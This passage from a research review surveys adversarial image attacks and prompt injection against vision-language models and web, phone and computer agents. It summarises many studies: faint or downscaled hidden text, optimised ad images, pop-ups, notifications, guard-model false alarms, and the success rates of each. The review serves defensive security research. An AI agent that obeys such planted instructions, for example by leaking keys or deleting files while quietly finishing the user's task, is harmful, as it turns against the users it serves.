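| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 94% | 100% |

An attack limited to 4/255 fails at least four times in five on the three GPT-6 models. At 16/255 the attack usually works, but most people in the survey noticed changes at half that limit. The paper still describes its changes as hard to detect, citing its own user study. Both findings may be right, since whether people notice depends so much on the pictures and on what they have been told.

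Many papers use a computed score instead of asking people. A common one is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look and gives 0 for identical ones. Researchers disagree about how to read it. Qian and Kang treat a score above 0.05 as a sign that a change is perceptible, and their main attack scores 0.033. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, averages 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255. It explicitly declines to call any of its changes imperceptible, because a low score indicates low measured distortion and does not establish that a person would see nothing.

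The premise also fails because some changes with a large norm are hard to see. Examples are the one-pixel shift and pale text on a pale background, which has a large norm if the two colours differ by more than 16 levels in at least one colour value.

### Whether an easier attack would do

Qian and Kang compared a subtly altered product photo with two cruder attacks, a "Best Deal" banner and a pop-up. The target was Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. An attack succeeded if the agent picked the expensive item despite the user's price constraint. The subtly altered photo succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 45% for the pop-up and 32% for the banner, but the attacker had the weights of the agent's model.

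When the attacker did not have the weights, the ranking depended on how much work the attacker did. A photo built using one open model succeeded 9 to 13% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The banner, which requires no computation, succeeded 13 to 19% of the time. A photo built using two open models at once did best, at 35 to 41%. The pop-up is not really an option for this attacker, since Qian and Kang's merchant cannot change the shop's interface.

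The subtle attack also takes less effort now than when Gilmer and colleagues wrote. Qian and Kang needed about 45 seconds on one data-centre GPU for each picture. Gilmer and colleagues' argument about effort still holds for stop signs, but it is weaker for a seller who can run published code.

### Where an ordinary appearance matters

Subtle changes are most useful when the attacker needs a person and a model to see different things in the same picture. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most deliberate example. It targets the guard model, a separate model that screens requests and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the main system. The attack makes the guard block harmless requests, whereas most attacks on guard models try to get harmful ones through.

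The attacker alters everyday photos, such as landscapes or pets, and posts them on public image sites. People unaware of the changes download the photos and use them in ordinary requests, like asking an editing service to remove the background. The guard flags the photos as violent or sexual and blocks the requests. A competitor might do this to make a service look broken, and annoyed customers might switch the guard off.

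The attacker cannot know what a user will type, so Shi and colleagues collect many unsafe images, run them through the guard's image encoder, and adjust the harmless photo until its vector is close to those of the whole group. Matching a single unsafe image worked less well because the altered photo picked up that image's peculiarities. A second loss term penalizes any failure by the guard to return the verdict "unsafe" on sample requests.

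They tested four open guard models on photos from two standard collections, with ten realistic requests written for each photo. The attack succeeded in 76 to 86% of tests at 16/255 and in 70 to 81% at 8/255. The attacker could also choose which category of harm the model reported. When the attacker aimed for violent crimes, Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model, put harmless photos in that category about 81% of the time. Compressing the photos as JPEGs, which many websites do, reduced success at 8/255 only from 78% to 71%.

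This scenario answers the objection about cruder attacks better than the stop sign example does. An openly violent picture would also trigger the filter, but nobody would put it in a request for a birthday card, and the filter would be right to block it. The attack spreads only because the photo looks normal to the people who pass it on.

The altered photos still do not have to be indistinguishable from the originals, because the attacker picks the photos and the people who download them never see the originals. The photos only have to be "non-suspicious". An attacker might even skip the alteration and collect ordinary photos that the filter already misjudges. The experiment cannot show how well that would work, because Shi and colleagues removed photos and requests that set off false alarms without an attack.

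Two of Shi and colleagues' assumptions also limit the threat. They assume the attacker has the guard's weights, and a photo made for one guard fooled another only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time. They present this low transfer rate as an advantage for a competitor, whose filter stays unaffected, but it also protects any service that keeps its guard private. They call the changes imperceptible based on example pictures and LPIPS scores of 0.21 and 0.31, which are four to six times the threshold that Qian and Kang use.

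In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) consider a broader case, in which people ask a VLM about a picture and trust the answer because they assume that it sees what they see. The researchers argue that for these users, "imperceptibility itself is the property that enables harm". They altered eight photos of well-known historical events by at most 8/255, so that image encoders would place them near the words "fake news", and asked six models whether the photos were authentic. The rate at which the models wrongly called them fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. The attack needed only PGD and public encoders, with no access to the six models.

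The same method works on product photos. All six models preferred a $440 Casio to a $50 watch, but all six switched after Zhang and colleagues altered the cheap watch's photo so that it resembled a Rolex to an encoder. A seller could post a picture of a Rolex instead, but a customer who received something else could point to the listing, and a moderator could take it down. The altered photo still shows people the real product. Zhang and colleagues describe the observer as an auditor who may look at the photo afterwards, so the seller mainly needs deniability.

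*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* also requires its attacker to follow the shop's rules. A seller may reword the product description but may not add false information or copy other listings. The rewording is visible, but it can still pass moderation because it breaks no rule. It is less certain that altered photos would pass. Zhang and colleagues replaced a photo in a screenshot of Amazon results, and Qian and Kang worked in a sandbox, so no real moderator reviewed the altered photos in either case.

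Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their images are not fully imperceptible, especially at high resolution. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed changes of up to 32/255. Verbose models can also reveal the attack, as when Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and called them Air Jordans. They reply that an attack can be worthwhile even if it fools only some users. This is fair, but they thereby concede that the attacker does not need an indistinguishable change, only a picture that does not look odd enough to make most people stop.

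### Invisible to whom

An attack can be invisible to some observers and not to others. There are at least four possible observers: the user, who may be watching the page or may have supplied the picture; a moderator, who checks what people upload to a site; a screenshot-based detector, which checks an image of the page for signs of an attack; and a text scanner, which searches the page's text or code for suspicious instructions.

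Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser company Brave, demonstrated this with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions into an image in a colour so close to its background that a person would hardly see them. The browser extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Filters that check only a page's text would miss these instructions because they existed only as pixels.

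*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that exploits the way many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted mix of several pixels in the original, so details that are unnoticeable at full size can combine into legible text. When the company used this attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and the system sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool had been set to approve such actions automatically.

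The user in that demonstration could not have found the instructions by inspecting the picture, however closely, because they appeared only in the shrunken copy that the model received. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, made this worse by displaying the full-size version. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or showing users the exact image the model receives. It considers it even more important to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

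The likely results for each observer look like this, where "escapes" means that the observer does not notice the attack:

| Attack | User | Moderator | Screenshot-based detector | Text scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered product photo | Usually escapes | Probably escapes, unless the change leaves visible texture | May escape if the detector misreads the photo as the agent does | Escapes, as there is no text |
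| Faint text inside an image | Escapes | Escapes a quick look | Caught if the detector reads faint text as well as the agent does | Escapes |
| Text that appears after downscaling | Escapes, unless the user sees the smaller version | Escapes at full size | Escapes at full size, but may be caught in the smaller version | Escapes |
| Plain instructions in a review | Caught if the user reads the review | Caught if the moderator reads it | Caught if the review is on screen and the detector recognises an instruction | Caught if the scanner recognises an instruction |

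Most of these entries follow from how the attacks work, and only a few have been tested. The pattern for text hidden in a page's HTML would be nearly the opposite of the pattern for faint text in an image, because a scanner can read the hidden text but a screenshot does not show it.

Sometimes the attacker wants people to see the content but software to miss it. Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit photos that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with high confidence, and made 100 versions altered so that encoders would mistake them for dolls or teddy bears. Neither detector flagged any of them, although a person would recognise the nudity at once. Here, a limit on visible change serves mainly to keep the content intact, as with the pirated boxing match, rather than to hide the attack.

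### Reasons other than security

Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers may keep studying small changes, but ask them to give a better reason than security. One reason is that an error found by an optimiser is still an error, and worth removing if possible. Small changes also make testing easier. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each colour value changes by a few levels, so researchers can test a model on any number of new pictures without paying anyone to label them.

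*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. A defending model could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. This removes the artificial limit on how much an attacker may change an image, but people have to judge every attack. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum commentary on Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that research on perturbative attacks is popular largely because it is convenient, since the problem fits in one short equation and needs no knowledge of any particular application. It adds that the results are funny.

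Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method and the 2018 critique, had intended small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 that had not happened. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for small images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own L∞ limit. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model.

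Goodfellow argues in a footnote to the critique that basic research on small changes may still matter for security later. Attackers have benefited from this research first, since the altered watch photo of 2026 was made with an algorithm that Madry and colleagues recommended in 2017 for training more robust classifiers.

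## What the attacker controls in an agent's surroundings

A doctored photo, planted review or fake message can mislead an agent only if it reaches the agent's model. Studies of agents therefore limit the attacker mainly by specifying which parts of a page, site or device the attacker can write to.

### From page to action

Suppose that a rival posts a review claiming that a kettle is dangerous, and an agent shopping for kettles opens the page. The review has to pass through five stages before it costs the seller a sale:

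1. The shop's server combines the review with the shop's own text and buttons, the seller's photo and perhaps an advertisement.
2. The agent's software turns the page into something a model can process. It may take a screenshot, or extract the HTML or the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page's elements. Some agents also run a captioner, a smaller model that describes each picture in words.
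3. The software puts the results into the model's context, next to the user's task, the developer's instructions and a record of earlier steps.
4. The model writes out what to do next.
5. A parser converts that text into a click or keystrokes, and the browser or operating system carries them out. The agent then observes the new state of the page and the loop starts again.

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) notes that in the third stage, the same words arrive as tokens if the software extracts the review from the HTML, or as image patches if it takes a screenshot.

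Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the later stages as three functions:

*y*ₜ = M(*I*ₜ ⊕ δ, *b*, *h*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = P(*y*ₜ),  *E*ₜ₊₁ = T(*E*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model M receives the user's harmless task *b*, the history *h*ₜ and the screenshot *I*ₜ, which contains the attacker's patch δ. It produces the text *y*ₜ, which the parser P turns into an action *a*ₜ. T describes how the action changes the environment *E*ₜ. The attacker controls only δ, so the attack can fail if the model ignores the patch, the parser rejects a malformed command, or the click misses.

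With some agents, an attack must also get past a second planning step. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) targets SeeAct, an agent framework that plans in two calls to the model. The first call uses the screenshot to describe the next action in words, and the second uses the HTML as well to find the matching button. An attack fails if it changes the description to name a button that isn't on the page.

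Planted content can also interfere after the model has seen the screen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that phone agents took about 3 to 12 seconds to work out their next step. The agents did not look at the screen again before acting. A notification that arrives in this gap can cover the button the agent has chosen, so the tap lands on something else.

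### Instructions that arrive as data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how planted text can take over an application, and named the attack indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves web pages or emails lets strangers write part of the prompt, whereas researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing it. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. In his August 2023 blog post *Compromising LLMs*, Willison called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection to date.

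An attacker can put text containing instructions where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The attacker can also hide the text, for example in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) reports tests of planted instructions on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and purpose-built applications with simulated search, email and memory. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display, changed its behaviour, usually for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a jailbreak, but accepted similar text when it came from a page. In the simulated applications, an email assistant forwarded the planted instructions to the user's contacts,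 and a chatbot saved them to its memory, where they took effect again in a later session. The attack on Copilot was less reliable and lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They tested Bing Chat on local pages to avoid putting live injections on the web. They noted that indirect injection takes little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model, whereas most earlier attacks on AI models had relied on optimisation.

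### Who can change what

Later studies place the attacker in different positions. The table orders these by how much of the agent's surroundings the attacker can change.

| What the attacker controls | Who has this control in practice | What must stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One image in a listing | A seller, or a forum user who posts a picture | Everything else on the page and, under a norm limit, nearly everything about the picture |
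| An advertisement slot | An advertiser, or a merchant who pays for a sponsored card | Everything outside the slot, including the site's buttons and code |
| A comment, message or email | Any account holder; for email, anyone who knows the address | The layout, and whatever other people wrote |
| A pop-up | The site's owner, or an advertiser if the site allows overlays | The page underneath, and the browser |
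| A whole site | Its owner, or someone who has broken into it | The browser, the user's task and the agent's instructions |
| The device or browser | Someone who has installed malicious software | At most the user's task and the model itself |

Positions that give an attacker more control aren't always harder to obtain. Anyone can set up a website, while an advertisement costs money and a listing requires a seller's account. But it is hard to get agents to visit a new website. Malicious software on the user's device gives an attacker the most control, but an attacker who has it can read the user's files directly and hardly needs the agent.

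Dai and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, object that studies often assume the attacker has too much control. They point to earlier attacks that required editing a web page's HTML or changing pixels across the whole rendered page.

### One photo in a listing

Wu and colleagues studied the attacker with the least control, a seller who alters one photo. They built 200 tasks on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. Each task has an ordinary user request, a "trigger" image for the attacker to alter, an attacker's goal, and a program that checks whether the agent fulfilled it. In some tasks the goal is "illusioning", or making the agent treat something false as true, such as a different colour or a lower price for a product. In others it is "goal misdirection", or making the agent do something the user did not ask for, such as posting a comment.

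The experiments used only requests that a good agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on the page with the trigger image. This is reasonable for a robustness test, since a run in which the agent never sees the image doesn't test the attack. But the success rates apply only to agents that have already reached the page, so a real seller's attack would presumably succeed less often.

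The study treats the agent as a graph in which each component is a node and arrows show where each component's output goes. Each arrow's weight is the share of runs in which the information it carries would achieve the attacker's goal if everything downstream followed it perfectly. Suppose the captioner's output promotes the attacker's goal in 80% of runs, and the model that picks the actions follows it in half of those runs. The arrow leaving the captioner then has a weight of 0.8, and the arrow leaving the second model has a weight of 0.4. Comparing the weights shows where the attack weakens.

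With GPT-4o picking the actions, the results were:

| Attack | What the seller changes | Weights the seller needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | One piece of text in the listing | None | 40% |
| Captioner attack | The photo, by at most 16/256 | The captioner's | 31% |
| CLIP attack on an agent that writes its own captions | The photo, by at most 16/256 | Only those of four public CLIP encoders | 19% |
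| CLIP attack on an agent without captions | The photo, by at most 16/256 | Only those of four public CLIP encoders | 10% |

In the captioner attack, the seller adjusts the photo to make an openly available captioner describe it with a sentence the seller chose. The captioner almost always produced what the seller wanted (the arrow leaving the captioner had a weight of 0.92), and GPT-4o acted on about a third of these captions.

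In an earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4V was asked to describe the altered photos itself. It did so accurately 95% of the time and never gave the attacker's caption. Yet an agent built on GPT-4V usually followed the false caption, even though it also had the screenshot. Removing the captioner would stop this attack, but the GPT-4V agent completed only 60% of ordinary tasks without captions, compared with 82% with them.

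The captioner also makes the seller's job easier because it processes each picture separately, so the photo's place on the page doesn't matter. Without a captioner, the altered photo has to work as a small part of a screenshot. In a simplified version of this problem, the CLIP attack succeeded 13% of the time when the photo was small and text on the page described the original, and 55% of the time when the photo was large and had no such text. Wu and colleagues suggest that phone apps may therefore be more exposed than websites.

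They also tested agents with extra components that check the agent's choices. An evaluator, which reviews a finished attempt and can request another, reduced the captioner attack's success from 31% to 25% when it received accurate captions, but raised it to 36% when it received the false ones too. With a component that scores possible actions in advance, the figures were 26% and 38%. The higher figures seem more realistic, since a checker that looks at the same page will normally see the same photo.

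One defence had GPT-4o caption every picture itself and override any text that disagreed. This reduced the captioner attack's success to nearly zero, but the CLIP attack could still corrupt 38% of these captions. Captioning them all is also expensive because most of the pages had more than ten pictures.

### Why one version has 75% and the other 67%

The first version of Wu and colleagues' study reports that the captioner attack on the GPT-4V agent had a success rate of 75% for illusioning and 57% for goal misdirection. The second version reports a single rate of 67% covering both kinds of goal.

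Neither version explains the change, but the numbers fit a weighted average in which about 55% of the tasks involve illusioning, since 0.55 × 75 + 0.45 × 57 ≈ 67. Applying the same weights to GPT-4o's separate rates of 48% and 11% gives about 31%, the figure in the later version. The lower headline figure therefore doesn't indicate that the attack became weaker or the agent more robust.

Combining the rates also hides that GPT-4o resisted instructions much better than false information. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Such training would help less against a caption that only states the wrong price.

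### An advertisement slot

Dai and colleagues let the attacker control a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot, like the space an advertiser or merchant might fill. The rest of the page, its HTML and the agent's instructions stay the same. The attacker tries to control the agent's next action. In one example, the user wants to add a film or programme to a watchlist, but the advertiser wants the agent to click a button in the advertisement instead.

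The attack redraws the region's original picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, using the agent's gradients to steer the result towards the chosen action. It then adjusts the darkest 30% of the pixels by up to 16/255, because people are less likely to notice changes there. Each picture takes about an hour to compute.

On 163 tasks from 137 websites, SeeAct chose the attacker's action and the correct button 70.2% to 97.2% of the time, depending on which of four open models it used. Plain written instructions in the same region succeeded only 3.7% to 27.0% of the time. Dai and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that could alter the whole screenshot, which they rebuilt without one of its components. It succeeded 17.2% to 75.4% of the time, so the larger area didn't make up for the weaker method.

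These results depend on the attacker having the weights of the agent's model. When Dai and colleagues tried pictures computed for one model on another, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, with 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better of two plain written instructions did about as well, with 13.5% on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests also used saved screenshots of a fixed size, and the attack worked less well at other resolutions. An advertiser can't know the size of each visitor's window, though Dai and colleagues expect that computing the picture for many sizes at once would help.

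In a user study, 30 people compared screenshots of this attack, an optimised advertisement, with screenshots of other attacks and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked the advertisement in 22 of 300 comparisons. It looked less suspicious than the other attacks, most of which contained visible instructions or pop-ups, but it may still look odd to someone who sees it on its own.

### Messages, emails and pop-ups

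*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that are not hidden from people, on the assumption that the user has handed over a task and is not watching. Its 306 test cases use copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attacker knows nothing about the user's task or the agent's design, and asks for something harmful, such as sending out private data or deleting a file. Three language models then vote on whether the agent tried to do it and whether it finished.

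Cao and colleagues use "computer-use agent" for one that works from screenshots and can also open files and run commands on the user's machine. Their browser-use agents stay within the browser. The rates at which some of these agents completed the malicious task were:

| Agent | Amazon (pop-up) | Booking.com (pop-up) | BBC (pop-up) | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
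| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser-use | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser-use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Messages and emails worked better than pop-ups on the computer-use agents, even though a pop-up requires more control over the page. The browser-use agents nearly always obeyed the pop-ups but often resisted messages. Comparing the two rows for Sonnet 3.7 doesn't isolate the effect of how an agent sees the page, because the two types of agent were tested on different cases and Anthropic's computer-use system had extra defences.

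The user's task also affected how often an agent attempted the malicious task. On the email platform, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 96.7% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% of the time when the user had asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits naturally into a task that already involves sending. An attacker who cannot see the user's request can still guess what people usually ask agents to do on a given site.

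Cao and colleagues argue that none of their attacks requires breaking into a platform. This is convincing for messages and emails, which anyone can send. But about three-quarters of the cases use pop-ups, and Amazon probably wouldn't let a seller open a window asking for a customer's files. In those cases, a site's owner or a careless advertising network is a more plausible attacker than an ordinary merchant.

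### The attacker's own page, and the user's phone

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker places a 700-by-500-pixel picture on a technical web page that the agent visits during an ordinary task. The picture contains no written instructions. The researchers computed changes to an initial image, of at most about 32 levels per colour value, to make the agent run a particular command, such as copying a private key, deleting a folder or stopping a VPN. The experiments ran on virtual machines and used web pages that the researchers had built.

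The study tested five agents built on open models in 600 cases, using images computed from each agent's own model weights. The model wrote the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the parser recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the machine ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model made for operating computers, wrote the text every time but never caused the intended damage. Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 complete successes. In some of these cases, the agent ran the attacker's command and then continued the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might notice nothing.

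The user's tasks all involved opening a terminal, which probably made the malicious commands fit in more easily. The attack also depended heavily on the picture's position. The picture produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 tests at its original coordinates, but in none of 96 tests at eight other positions. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls one region of a page, but the attacker here also has to control the layout. A site's owner has that control, but a seller whose photo moves around in search results does not.

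Chen and colleagues found that an attacker can control part of a phone's screen without access to the phone, which is a weaker assumption than control of the device. Their attacker sends text messages, which appear as notifications on top of whatever app the agent is using. A notification covers about 13.4% of a phone's screen, compared with 1.2% on a laptop, but shows only about 40 characters when collapsed.

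Combining misleading notifications with well-timed interruptions affected agents in up to 93% of tasks, though affected agents could still complete their tasks. In one configuration, notifications misled the agent in 81% of tasks, but its completion rate fell by only one percentage point.

### Words inside a picture

An attacker who controls a picture can also write text on it, which researchers often call a typographic attack. According to *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attack can still work after someone prints the text and photographs it in a real scene.

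*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested models with 1,000 harmful requests, presented either as ordinary text or as black letters on a white image. This is a jailbreak, since the user supplies the image and tells the model to follow it, but it also measures whether instructions work as well in an image as in text. Two models complied less often with the images, even though safety training is based mostly on text. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the text versions and 8% of the images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. Two other models showed little difference. Letters six pixels high almost never worked.

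*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used newer models and an attack that revises its wording after each failure. It counted an attack as successful when the model called a tool as instructed. With the text at the top of the image, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With letters eight pixels high, it succeeded 7% of the time on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5. When the text had almost no contrast with the page, both rates fell to zero.

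Text faint enough for people to overlook may be too faint to work on these two models. Faint text did work on the Comet browser, which first extracted it from the screenshot, so whether it works may depend more on the agent's software than on the model's ability to read faint text.

### The studies compared

| Study | Attacker | What it controls | Model access | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
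| Greshake and colleagues | Author of a page or email | Text that the model retrieves | None | The planted behaviour appears | Demonstrations only |
| Wu and colleagues, captioner attack | Seller | One photo, within 16/256 | Captioner's weights | The agent fulfils the attacker's goal on a test site | 31% (GPT-4o), 67% (GPT-4V) |
| Wu and colleagues, CLIP attack | Seller | One photo, within 16/256 | None; uses public encoders | Same | 10% to 19% (GPT-4o) |
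| Dai and colleagues | Advertiser or merchant | A region of about 300 by 300 pixels | Full weights | The agent picks the attacker's action and button on a saved page | 70.2% to 97.2%; 10.5% on average after transfer |
| Cao and colleagues | Advertiser or sender of messages | A visible pop-up, message or email | None | The agent completes the malicious task, according to three language models | 0% to 51% (computer-use), 17% to 100% (browser-use) |
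| Liu and colleagues | Owner of a page | A picture of 700 by 500 pixels in a fixed place | Full weights | The machine's state changes as intended | 20.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Sender of text messages | Phone notifications | None | Notifications mislead or disrupt the agent | Up to 93% |
| *Repeat-After-Me* | Someone who can write on an image | Visible text | Repeated queries | The model calls a tool as instructed | 47% to 85% |

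In this table, a seller who controls one photo and an advertiser who controls one slot both achieve high success rates when they have the weights of the right model. Attackers who control much more don't reliably succeed more often, partly because the stricter studies count an attack as successful only if it changes something on a machine, while others require only that the agent make a wrong choice.

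### Where pixel attacks and planted content meet

Several of these attacks don't fit the distinction researchers usually draw between making small changes to pixels and planting readable instructions on a page. The optimised advertisement is planted content that everyone can see, but the attacker uses gradients to make it effective. The captioner attack slightly changes a photo, which puts a written sentence in the model's context, much as a planted comment would.

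Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, combine the two methods by starting with text in an image and altering the pixels within an L∞ limit so that encoders place the image closer to the words it contains. *Reading Between the Pixels* had found that attacks succeed more often when the image and text are closer, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 between distance and success rate. Balakrishnan and Mendapara add that closeness isn't enough if the model cannot read the text or refuses to follow it.

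A norm limit is a poor measure of how well hidden such attacks are. Balakrishnan and Mendapara start with a picture that already contains the malicious words, so keeping the changes small does not hide them. In Dai and colleagues' attack, the limit of 16/255 applies only to the adjustment of dark pixels, and the diffusion model redraws the rest of the picture with no such limit.

The remaining contrast is between content that an attacker computes for a particular model and content that any capable model can read. Computed content needs the right weights or a close substitute, and sometimes an exact position or screen size. Readable content needs none of these, but people and text scanners can read it too. Wu and colleagues' results with GPT-4o offer the most direct comparison, since the attacks target the same model on the same set of sites. Planted text did better than the altered photo,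 even when the seller had the captioner's weights. But Wu and colleagues had also tuned the text somewhat, by choosing wording that worked well on GPT-4V.

An attacker who controls an advertisement slot can use written instructions or an optimised picture, and the better choice depends on which agents visit the page. If the agents run a known open model at a predictable screen size, an optimised picture works far better than written instructions and looks more like an ordinary advertisement. Against the closed models that Dai and colleagues tested, a picture optimised for an hour worked almost no better than a written sentence, though it contained no words that a moderator could object to.

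## What the attacker knows, and whether it adapts to the defence

Dai and colleagues' optimised advertisement succeeded up to 97.2% of the time when the attacker had the weights of the agent's model, and 10.5% of the time on average when it had only the weights of another model. The attacker's goal and advertisement slot were the same in both cases. Knowing the defence can matter as much. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of planted instructions. When the attacker could rework the instructions against each defence, over 95% got through.

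Papers sometimes call an attacker "strong" without separating knowledge of the model from knowledge of the defence, but an attacker can have either without the other. For example, it might have the weights of an open agent but know nothing about the filter in front of it, or know a published filter in detail but have no access to the closed model behind it.

### Grades of access to the model

Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two kinds of black-box access. Some black-box attackers receive scores in response to a query, such as the probability of each possible next token, while others see only the finished text or action. In attacks on images, the attacker may instead have the weights of just one component, or may be unable to query the target at all.

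| Access | What the attacker can use | Where this is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, gradients and internal states | Agents built on an openly released model |
| Image encoder only | Weights and gradients of the encoder | Products built on a public encoder |
| Queries with scores | Outputs and their probabilities | Some programming interfaces |
| Queries without scores | Finished text or actions | Any product the attacker can sign up for |
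| None | Other models, used as surrogates | Closed agents that somebody else runs |

An attacker could realistically have access to only a VLM's encoder, because many VLMs reuse a public one. Mei and colleagues call this grey-box access. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (August 2026) attacked four small open VLMs through their encoders alone. The encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters, so computing gradients through them takes much less computation than through the whole model. The saving is greater for larger models. According to Zini and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL shares its encoder with the small version they tested, but the encoder is only 0.9% of the larger model. If the weights are identical, an attacker could prepare an image for the large model on hardware that could not run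 the model itself.

The researchers paired 1,000 photos at random with 1,000 others. For each pair, they adjusted the first photo until the encoder's vectors for it were close to those for the second. They also ran an untargeted version. They capped changes to pixel values at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13, 26 and 51 levels out of 255. Each VLM then described the altered photo in one sentence, and another language model judged whether the attack had worked.

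| Model | Description no longer fits the original | Description fits the chosen photo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% to 98% | 9% to 25% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | Nearly 100% | 41% to 47% |
| FastVLM-7B | Over 99% | 26% to 30% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93% to 97% | About 2% |

It was much easier to spoil a description than to make the model give a chosen one, although the attacker had the same weights in both cases. The random pairing contributes to this, because it might require a model to describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Zini and colleagues consider Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but the attack's success rate did not rise when the limit quadrupled, which suggests that the search was failing for some other reason. They also call their changes imperceptible, which is hard to believe when a change can be 51 levels.

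An attack on the encoder also works across tasks. Mei and colleagues found that a white-box attack tuned to spoil captions did little harm when the model had to answer questions about the same picture, whereas their encoder attack harmed both tasks. They also found that pictures computed against encoders trained to resist attacks carried over to other VLMs better than those computed against ordinary encoders. Hardening a public encoder protects the models that use it, but also gives attackers a better surrogate.

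### The failed search for transferable image jailbreaks

An attacker without access to any part of the target model must build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. By 2024, researchers had shown that such transfer attacks could work with altered images on classifiers and with text jailbreaks on chatbots. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) expected image jailbreaks to transfer too, but largely failed to produce any that did.

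One study used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 built for the study. Each attack optimised one image to make harmful answers to many different requests more likely. A separate language model then scored whether the answers were both harmful and useful to the person asking. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

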